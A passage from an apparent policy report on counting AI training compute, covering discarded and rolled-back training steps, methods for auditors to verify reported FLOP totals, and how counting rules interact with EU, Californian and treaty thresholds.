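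Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues provoked spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike.

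Bad data can still cause a spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. The developers left the text in because it was hard to remove and the spikes had no measurable effect on training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

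Some developers now keep training through a narrow loss spike, because the loss recovers within a few steps, and roll back only for a wide one. *K2-V2* (2025) gives an example of each from the same run. Its successor, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes six openly released language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and records rollbacks in unusual detail. The largest model has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps.

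During that run, a program checked the loss every 30 minutes and relaunched training from a recent checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten steps. In 40 cases the run went back further than the latest checkpoint, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a loss spike. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, just under 1% of pre-training. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest one in its phase of training, the 40 would have discarded 36% as many steps as the run retained, but the true figure is probably much lower.

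Restarting from the latest checkpoint did not always help. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next few steps. The run got past that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later, the run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint until a rollback of another 500 steps solved the problem.

None of the updates from these discarded steps remain in the final weights. Some of the steps still contributed by the counterfactual test, because nobody could have known that a checkpoint was a bad starting point before seeing the run fail from it. The developers let the restarts repeat on purpose, so that an engineer would notice the pattern and decide how far to go back. But they can hardly have learned much from the fortieth failure that they had not learned from the tenth. To measure how much the rollbacks contributed,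 someone would have to train the model again without them, which would take another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A spike can also lead developers to change a model's design. The developers of MIST, a family of chemistry models, found that the loss did not recover after some spikes, and they could not trace the problem to particular data. According to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), they prevented further spikes by changing the order of operations in each layer and one of the optimiser's settings. The failed training therefore influenced every step of the later runs. But earlier research had shown that the new layer design made training more stable, so a team that started with it might not have needed the failed training to arrive at it.

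Chen and colleagues found another kind of failure that calls for a new recipe. Some of their models trained normally for a long time and then got steadily worse, because rounding errors had built up in the layer that produces the predictions. Using 32-bit numbers for that layer's arithmetic prevented the failure in their tests. A developer that learned this by losing most of a long run would add to its compute, while one that learned it from the paper would not.

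Ling's developers avoided some rollbacks by skipping the update when the program detected a spike and putting the data back into a later batch. For each skipped update, the chips still did at least a forward pass, which had no effect on the weights. The program needed that pass to detect the spike, so the pass contributes by the counterfactual test, much as a rejected sample does.

### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

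Developers often train a model past its best checkpoint and then go back to that checkpoint. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model, to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. They trained it for 158 steps and tested four checkpoints on 67 tasks.

| Checkpoint | Tasks solved | Test runs |
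|---|---|---|
| Step 75 | 46 | 1 |
| Step 100 | 52.5 | 4 (average) |
| Step 125 | 51 | 1 |
| Step 158 | 49 | 1 |

The developers released the checkpoint from step 100, so the released weights include no updates from the other 58 steps, which were 37% of the run. But without any later steps, the developers could not have known that further training wouldn't help. By the counterfactual test, the later steps therefore contributed to the choice of checkpoint, although keeping their updates would have made the model worse. Whether the released weights include a step's update doesn't determine whether that step improved the released model.

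The gain in capability is uncertain. The step 100 checkpoint solved 3.5 more tasks than the last checkpoint, or about 5 percentage points, but it solved only 1.5 more than the step 125 checkpoint, a difference that could be due to chance. The discarded steps also used little compute, about an hour on eight chips at 65 seconds per step.

Sandha and colleagues then trained a second version, which stores some of its weights with fewer bits. They knew from the first run roughly how far the weights should move from their starting values, and they chose step 100 again from that distance alone, before evaluating any checkpoint. This run also continued well past step 100, but the later steps contributed nothing by either test because the developers already had the information they needed to stop.

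A developer can also average several checkpoints instead of choosing one. The largest *K2-Horizon* model began mid-training from the average of four checkpoints taken during the last 4,500 steps of pre-training. All of those steps contributed to the averaged weights, so none of them were discarded.

### Filtered samples and abandoned branches

Discarded samples help make a model more capable only if the filter can tell good samples from bad ones. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on 10. If a reliable test picked the 10 correct answers, the developer had to generate the others to find them. If the filter chose at random, the developer could have generated only 10 answers and got an equally good dataset. The counterfactual test can therefore give different results for two runs that use the same amount of compute and have the same rejection rate.

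Filtering can even make a dataset worse. *K2-Horizon* describes pre-training on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of which the team did not check for correct answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filtering would make the data less varied. The team did remove text with more widespread faults, such as endless repetition. If the argument is right, a developer that rejected every wrong solution would use more compute per retained token and benefit less from that compute. The argument applies less to Sandha and colleagues, who trained their model to imitate actions and kept only successful attempts.

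Dropped rollout groups also contribute indirectly to the model's capability under the counterfactual test, because the developer usually can't tell which tasks will be useful before generating rollouts for them.

Abandoned branches work in a similar way, but people usually make the selection, and it is harder to say what they needed to know. Sandha and colleagues stopped one run at step 105 because the weights stored in 4 bits had not changed, and they left those weights frozen in the version they released. They may have learned to do this from the failed run, but they could also have calculated from the first run's update that the learning rate would have to be about a hundred times higher before the 4-bit weights began to move. Whether the failed run contributed depends on whether they did that calculation before starting it, which can't be determined from a FLOP count.

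### How much selection adds

Statistics gives a rough idea of how much a developer can gain by training several candidates and keeping the best. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2 exceeds the mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of 10 by 1.54 and the best of 100 by 2.51. The gain grows much more slowly than the compute, which is proportional to the number of candidates. Random error in the evaluation also reduces the gain. If that error varies as much as the candidates' real ability, the expected gain from choosing among ten falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations.

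Two runs of the same recipe can differ because of the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. Training with several seeds and keeping the best model is an inefficient use of compute unless the differences are large. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a run with ten times the compute would have about 11% lower loss. For the best of ten ordinary runs to match that, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 7% of the loss, which seems implausibly high for a stable recipe.

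Choosing between recipes can bring larger gains, and the developer can test recipes on small models. *K2-Horizon* compared three mixtures of training data this way. It predicted that the mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion, about two points behind the best mixture on the benchmark average. The paper considered new and varied data more important than the mixture.

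Choosing a better text classifier gave Reflection AI a gain equivalent to 35% more compute, also measured on small models. Neither company had to train its largest model several times to make these choices. An experiment's value depends on what the company learns from it, and a small experiment can affect a run that uses far more compute.

This evidence is limited. The two-point gap is a prediction, Reflection AI measured its gain on small models, and three of the four checkpoint scores come from single test runs. None of these figures isolates the effect of random seeds or measures what an abandoned full-scale run adds. They support the claim that selection can improve a model, but they do not justify treating a discarded FLOP as equal to a retained one.

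### What scaling laws support

Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds should be based on pre-training compute because researchers fitted scaling laws to that quantity. The same argument supports excluding discarded work, because the laws leave out the search for a good learning rate or data mixture. If one company finds a recipe through a thousand experiments and another copies it, the laws predict the same loss for both companies' models at the same training compute.

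The counterargument is that the link between training compute and capability becomes less useful as more of a model's ability comes from search and generated data. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and colleagues report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that compute predicts average performance over many tasks to some extent but is unreliable for individual tasks. They note that the fifth of R1's compute spent after pre-training improved its reasoning disproportionately, but caution that one model may not be representative.

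Pre-training compute alone is an incomplete predictor of a model's capability, but adding every discarded FLOP to it would not necessarily improve the prediction. Researchers could test this by comparing how well retained compute and total executed compute predict the performance of the same models. They would need many developers to publish both figures, with generated data, failed runs and lost steps listed separately. Until then, the case for counting discarded work is strongest where a reliable filter selects the training data, and weakest for steps lost to hardware faults.

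## What outsiders can check

Even if developers published compute totals for both the work they kept and all the work they ran, outsiders would have few ways to confirm them. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check a reported total or to find out whether a company had disclosed all its large runs.

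Erben and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's training computation, training time and energy consumption, and that it lets the authorities request more information. They also list records a developer could supply before training starts, such as the number of chips for each stage, the expected utilisation and the estimated rate of hardware failures. These are forecasts, so they can't show how many steps the run later lost, but a regulator could compare them with the final figures.

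Independent researchers have less information to work with. When a developer doesn't publish its utilisation, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models of a similar period. This method could have greatly overstated Beam's total compute.

### Comparing two totals

Erben and colleagues propose a concordance check that needs no new technology. The developer reports two totals for training compute, one calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens and the other from chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. The regulator compares the two and can ask for the inputs behind each. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a gap between a factor of two and a factor of ten calls for an explanation.

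Beam's pre-training would pass easily. Its hardware total is only about 1.4 times the operation count, even before correcting for restarts and other jobs, and Reflection AI's records would account for most of the difference.

However, agreement within a factor of ten is too loose to show which side of a threshold a model is on. A developer could report 6 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 3 × 10^25 by the other. These figures differ by only a factor of five, but the EU's threshold lies between them.

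The check reveals discarded work only when there is a lot of it. Steps lost to crashes usually change the hardware total by a few per cent, and full recomputation changes it by a third, so both stay well within the margin expected from honest reporting. In reinforcement learning, a developer that dropped half its rollouts would have a hardware total about 1.7 times the arithmetic in its updates, which would still not stand out. If it kept only a tenth of the generated tokens, the ratio would be 4.3, and the regulator would have reason to ask about the discarded tokens. The ratio alone would not show whether the cause was dropped rollouts, recomputation or a wrong value for utilisation.

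Erben and colleagues concede that the check can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs for both totals. If the developer also calculates utilisation from its own token count, the totals will agree even if both are wrong. They suggest that regulators estimate chip hours from the energy used in training, which gives a third total, or obtain records from the company that rents out the chips.

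A cloud company's records are harder for the developer to influence, but they give only an upper bound on the size of a run. They are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU often could not demand the records. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme in which developers request the records as proof of compliance.

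A regulator could also use scaling laws to infer from a model's test results how much compute its pre-training probably took. This requires no confidential records, but it can't distinguish a better training recipe from more compute. Reflection AI's improved selection of web text, for example, would appear as 35% more compute than the company used. The method could flag a reported figure that is far too low, but it can't reveal discarded steps, because they don't affect the model's performance.

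### What internal records add

An auditor could learn much more about discarded work from internal records such as a cluster's scheduler log, which lists each job, the chips it occupied, and when it started and ended. The log includes failed runs, abandoned branches and experiments, even those that left no saved weights. It measures chip time, so the auditor also needs each job's utilisation to calculate how much computation it did.

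A checkpoint history shows the path to the final weights, which is needed to count retained work. It is a poor record of rollbacks, because an attempt that crashes before its next save leaves no checkpoint. One *K2-Horizon* run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint, and the saved weights alone would reveal few of those attempts. The training program's step log would show them, because the same step numbers appear repeatedly.

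Rejected samples and dropped rollouts appear only in data records, so an auditor needs those records to apply the Commission's rule for cumulative compute. They are also among the most sensitive records, because they show how a company makes its training data.

The auditor then has to establish that the records are genuine. Ansari describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves the weights and notes which data it used. The auditor repeats the training between two recorded points and checks that the result matches.

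Repeating the steps between two checkpoints would take about 0.05% of the compute used for Beam's pre-training. If a tenth of the recorded intervals were false, checking 30 at random would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one false interval, and would take 1.6% of the pre-training compute. Ansari rates the method as needing more research, because nobody has yet developed protocols that are both efficient and provably secure.

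An auditor can check generated text in a similar way, by re-running a sample of the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that for a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, this would take about 0.001% of the service's daily compute, or 0.16% under much more demanding assumptions. The same approach could confirm a log of dropped rollouts if the developer had kept their text. For a run like Beam's, the auditor would also need the version of the weights that generated each part of a rollout, because different parts could come from different versions.

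Repeating a developer's declared work shows that it happened, but doesn't rule out undeclared work, which is what concerns a regulator worried about under-reporting. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss an approach that comes closer to ruling it out. The hardware takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and stores a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The developer must later produce the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next.

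Random snapshots sample all of a chip's work, including work the developer later discards. If abandoned branches took 20% of the chip time, about 20% of the snapshots would come from them. However, auditors see a lot of confidential material, and skilled engineers may need a long time to examine it. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying regulators' access, or keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident.

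### A signed tally for each result

Cloud companies can act as intermediaries between a developer and its own government, but rival states may not agree on anyone to inspect their data centres. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose adding a small processor to each AI chip that checks what the chip does and produces evidence which other parties can trust. A secure enclosure protects both, and the design is open to inspection. For counting FLOP, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called the Interlock. The count works as follows:

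1. The chip is turned off and on again, which clears its memory. The Interlock gives the new session an identification number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
2. While the chip works, the Interlock updates the count, for example from the chip's own performance counters.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches a log. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
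4. The receiving chip's Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, it can carry a signed certificate containing the log.

Separate entries for each session prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to a second chip, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If the chips kept only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Its log instead lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for the second chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If a developer merges two models that share a base, the entries for the base overlap, so it is also counted only once.

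The logs are small enough to send with the data. An entry for another chip takes about 28 bytes, so a log of a million sessions takes around 30 megabytes. Recording every operation would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a record would grow by a gigabyte per second in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls these records "receipts". An auditor or a program can trace them from the final weights back to the random numbers with which training began. The chips can also combine the receipts into a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact total or how the developer trained the model.

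The receipts trace the training that produced the weights, so they can leave out abandoned branches. The hypothetical company ran experiments, trained two branches from a halfway checkpoint and later cancelled a variant. The tally for its released weights would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP, although its chips executed 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

This works only if the company restarts its chips between the branches. The Interlock counts everything a chip has done since its last restart, because any of it could have influenced the next result. If the same chips trained the losing branch first and were not restarted, the winning branch's tally would include the losing branch's FLOP. Steps lost in a rollback would count for the same reason. The tally is therefore an upper bound on the compute that produced the weights, and it gets closer to the retained total when the chips restart more often.

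Rejected samples could instead make the tally too low. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic reasoning. Suppose 100 chips each generate and test one sample, and only ten send theirs on. No receipt would include the other 90 chips' work. If one chip generated all 100 samples and sent the best ten at the end, its count would include every attempt. The Commission's rule treats both cases the same way.

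The tally would also include some work that the Commission leaves out. If a teacher model was trained on chips with an Interlock, and a student model was then trained on text the teacher wrote, the student's log would include the compute used to train the teacher. The tally would include recomputation too, because it counts everything the chips execute. A regulator could subtract these items only if the developer disclosed a more detailed log, which would reduce the privacy that makes the proposal attractive.

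A supposedly ordinary dataset from outside the cluster could contain the results of earlier computation. So under the proposal, the Interlock records how much outside data comes in and a hash of it. An auditor can later inspect samples from the dataset to confirm that people wrote it.

### What power readings show

An estimate based on the chips' electricity use covers all executed work, because a training step that is later discarded draws as much power as one that is kept. However, it can't show which part of that work contributed to the final weights.

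A 2026 experiment tested how accurate such an estimate could be. A researcher trained small language models on two linked V100 chips in 88 configurations, varying features such as model width and depth, text length and batch size. Each configuration ran ten times. Software on the chips recorded their power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them, and a separate program calculated the true number of FLOP from the sizes of the matrices.

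The researcher used two thirds of the configurations to calibrate each estimator and the rest to test it, repeating this with 200 random splits. A simple linear formula using all three measurements had a median error of 15.1% on the test configurations. The error was 12.9% using power alone and 10.4% for a small neural network that used all the measurements. The linear formula subtracted the power that idle chips draw, so time spent waiting for a restart would add little to the formula's total.

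A median error of 10.4% would be useful to a regulator with no other independent figure, but it is several times larger than the share of steps that Beam probably lost to crashes. Power readings this accurate could help reveal an abandoned branch that used half the compute, but ordinary rollbacks would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

The experiment was also very different from a large run. It used two chips from 2017, while Beam's pre-training used 6,144 much newer ones, and it trained on random tokens using only 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit numbers could change the energy per operation, so the estimator would need to be recalibrated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends similar measurements to the H200, a more recent Nvidia chip, but results from a single chip are still weak evidence about a cluster of thousands.

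Accuracy also falls when an operator tries to make the readings misleading. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide, but a much tighter one if an auditor can re-run the declared work.

Detecting a training run from power readings is easier than measuring its size. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in the power use of simulated data centres. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method found at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings per second. The method could alert an inspector to an undeclared run, but it doesn't measure the run's total FLOP.

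Power readings and signed tallies are most useful together. For the company with two branches, a perfect meter would show 6 × 10^24 FLOP more than the tally, and the company would have to explain the difference. Petrie and colleagues describe a more complete version called compute accounting, in which a developer produces receipts for all the work in its data centres. The work and the verified idle time must add up to the chips' full capacity. An auditor could then confirm the total for a whole project, including failed runs, as long as the developer used no chips outside the scheme.

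### Readiness and cost

Existing methods mostly measure chip time or total work. Ansari classes cloud companies' records, physical inspections and rough power monitoring as ready for use. On-chip FLOP counting, proof-of-learning and the receipts need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread enough. A treaty therefore could not rely on signed tallies before the early 2030s.

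Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the price of a large cluster. Their estimates for its four main parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. But chip makers would have to cooperate, and the finished hardware would add to the cost of every chip. Their rough guess is that an increase of 1 to 2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulations required the hardware.

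Proposals for international agreements reflect the same difference in readiness. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into the chips, and three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement costs to rise as a treaty's compute threshold falls, because more organisations could then exceed it.

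The five counting rules need different evidence:

| Counting rule | Evidence an auditor needs | Confidentiality cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic the finished model required | Architecture, training tokens for each stage, and repeated training on sample intervals | High: reveals the model's design and the size of its dataset | Reports are possible now; secure methods for repeating training need research |
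| What the hardware executed | Number of chips, running time and measured utilisation, checked against cloud records or power | Low for totals, higher for detailed logs | Records exist now; power-based totals are experimental |
| Retained work | Checkpoint history and step log, or a signed tally | High for checkpoints, low for a tally that gives only an upper limit | Logs exist now; signed tallies need research |
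| Work that contributed to capability | Tokens generated before filtering, the models that generated them, and the history of any inherited weights | Very high: reveals how the company makes its data | Depends on developers' own records; a tally would cover only part |
| The whole development project | Scheduler logs for every cluster, with all capacity accounted for | Low for a yearly total, very high for a list of experiments | Billing totals exist now; full compute accounting needs research |

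## What each count does to a legal threshold or report

An auditor with all of this evidence would still need to know which work the law counts. Statutes usually cover this in only a few words, so the total often depends on how a developer or regulator interprets them.

### The wording of the laws

The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The word "cumulative" brings in the stages after pre-training, but it doesn't settle whether a step that the run lost and repeated counts once or twice. The Commission's guidelines count rejected samples if the data are private and exclude failed experiments if people only learned from them, but they also leave open how to count rolled-back steps.

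California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Its total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. On a plain reading, a training run would include everything the chips did during it, including rolled-back steps and recomputation. A developer could argue that only the run that produced the weights counts. Rollouts more clearly count, because generating them is part of reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs, but a separate run that failed before the original run began seems to fall outside it.

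New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, and lawmakers have amended it to follow California's framework more closely.

Two earlier federal rules used the same threshold. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but didn't define which operations counted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked. The diffusion rule, an export control the US government published in January 2025 and rescinded that May, applied the 10^26 threshold to the weights of closed models.

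### Notifying the European Commission

The EU has the most detailed procedure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's cumulative compute before starting the large pre-training run, since it has to plan the run and reserve chips by then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is below that, the provider must keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute during training and after release, and the two weeks start when it learns that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

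The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. The provider may choose its own method, as long as it judges the estimate to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document its assumptions and uncertainties.

A rule that counts discarded work makes early estimates harder. Suppose a provider plans 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement-learning updates. It expects to keep half of the rollout tokens, so it budgets 2 × 10^24 for generation, for a planned total of 9.5 × 10^24. If only a quarter of the tokens are usable, generation takes 4 × 10^24 and the total rises to 1.15 × 10^25. The provider did nothing wrong at the start, but it now has two weeks to notify.

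In the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues propose that providers notify when they commit the resources for pre-training. They also call for more clarity about how certain a provider must be that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines require notification when a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, but they don't give a percentage.

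The 30% margin is wide compared with most of the differences between counting rules. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total of up to 1.24 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The estimate has to reflect the provider's best judgement, so the provider isn't allowed to pick the lowest figure in the range. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a low estimate was the provider's best judgement or was chosen because it was convenient.

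A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the resulting presumption. With its notification, it can submit benchmark results and other evidence that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission will consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds 10^25. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid classification by citing safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

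The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A few per cent more or less compute therefore determines only whether the duties apply at first and who has to argue for changing that.

The guidelines also treat a large pre-training run and everything the provider later develops from it as one model. In the earlier example, a developer trained a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and made five variants with 5 × 10^23 each. Taken separately, each variant has a total of 8.5 × 10^24. If all five are stages of one model, a literal reading gives 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider could answer that no variant's compute contributed to the capabilities of the others. The guidelines don't address this conflict.

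### When another company modifies the model

If someone other than the original provider trains a model further, the European Commission regards them as the provider of a new model when the modification took more than a third as much training compute as the original. This criterion is only indicative, and the modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification. A modifier that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is classed as having systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must itself notify the Commission.

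Under this rule, a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to report it. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, because inherited compute counts. But the company added only 22% of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't become a provider, and the original provider's model is below the threshold. If the original provider had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify.

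The choice of count affects both sides of the ratio. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, so the limit, a third of that, is 1.1 × 10^24. If Beam's reinforcement learning took another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and all of it counts, the limit doubles to 2.2 × 10^24. A company that modified Beam with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be a provider under the first count but not under the second. Counting more of the original model's compute therefore makes the rule more lenient for anyone who modifies the model.

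For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, and it is unclear whether generating rollouts does. Anyone who modifies Beam would have to resolve that question and get Reflection AI's figures to work out their own legal position.

### The review of the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without new legislation. According to its FAQ, the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary" to keep up with technology.

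Pressure to raise the threshold began before the rules applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

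In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported two months later that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

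The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the July 2026 amendments mentions no change to the 10^25 threshold, and Ansari still listed it as in force in September. So the Commission had apparently not adopted a delegated act to change it by then.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would have a larger effect than most disputes about counting. The threshold would then match California's, although different work would still count under the two laws.

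### The 10,000-chip run

The invented run from the section on retained work used 10,000 chips for 30 days. A quarter of the arithmetic it executed was recomputation, and it later lost 5% of its steps.

| Count | Total | Range with a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the chips executed | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.52 × 10^25 |
| Retained steps, with recomputation | 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.44 × 10^25 |
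| All steps, without recomputation | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25 |
| Retained steps, without recomputation | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 |

The run exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on a hardware count but not on a count of retained model FLOP. The result depends on whether recomputation is counted, and including or excluding the lost steps doesn't change it. Since the Commission excludes recomputation, the provider's estimate would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the lost steps or 8.3 × 10^24 without them, neither of which requires notification.

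All four ranges include the threshold, so a regulator that looked only at the ranges couldn't tell which rule the provider had used. The margin allows for honest measurement error, but it doesn't make counting the wrong quantity acceptable. A provider that knew exactly how much of its compute was recomputation would have no reason to include it in the count.

### How close a model has to be

A wider counting rule that multiplies a model's total by a factor k changes the legal result only if the narrower total lies between 1/k of the threshold and the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the EU threshold under every rule. Full recomputation would raise its total to about 5.1 × 10^25, still only about half of California's threshold.

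Growth in training compute gives another way to judge the size of the effect. Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months for frontier systems, or fourfold growth a year. At that rate, a wider rule makes a company's largest models cross the threshold earlier by the following amounts:

| What the wider rule adds | Factor | Narrow totals affected, in FLOP | How much earlier models cross |
|---|---|---|---|
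| Lost steps, 3% extra | 1.03 | 9.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 | About 8 days |
| Full recomputation | 1.33 | 7.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | About 2.5 months |
| Rollout generation, in the example below | 1.83 | 5.5 × 10^24 to 10^25 | About 5 months |
| A teacher's training and outputs, in the earlier distillation example | 19 | 5.2 × 10^23 to 10^25 | About 2 years |

The third row assumes that reinforcement learning accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in the model's updates and that the developer trains on a tenth of the tokens it generates. For comparison, raising the threshold tenfold would delay the crossing by about 20 months.

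A regulator can therefore be relaxed about counting the compute lost to crashes, but not the compute used for generated data or teacher models. Beam may be an example. Its pre-training used only a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but pre-training and reinforcement learning together would reach the threshold if the chips in the reinforcement-learning campaign averaged about 12% of their peak, not counting recomputation. An outsider can't tell from the published figures whether the chips averaged that much.

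### Limits in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements use a much wider range of thresholds than the laws do. Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would set the ban at 10^25. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would require a licence from 10^25 and ban training above 10^27.

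A ban needs a clearer definition than a duty to notify. If a power failure pushes a run over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the provider has to notify the regulator and take on some further obligations, whereas a state whose treaty limit is crossed in the same way may have broken an international agreement by accident. This is a reason to use a count the developer can fix in advance, such as the arithmetic the model requires. But states that distrust each other would want a count that inspectors can check against the hardware, such as executed work. A treaty could combine the two by limiting planned arithmetic and allowing a fixed percentage on top for lost steps.

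Scher and colleagues also propose a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Whether rollouts count matters more here, because generating them can take most of the compute at that stage. For example, if a developer's updates take 5 × 10^22 FLOP and it trains on a tenth of the tokens it generates, generation adds 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The stage then totals 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP if rollouts count, which is over the limit, and half the limit if they don't.

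Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre those above 10^20, which correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips at their dense 16-bit peak. A speed limit avoids the question of which steps count because it depends only on the hardware. It can also be stricter than a limit on total compute. A cluster running constantly at a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

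Arguments in the treaty proposals and the EU debate also support moving the compute threshold in opposite directions. *Toward a Global Regime* argues that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so a fixed limit becomes too high. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect limits to fall over time. In the EU, critics call the threshold outdated because more and more models exceed it, which favors raising it.

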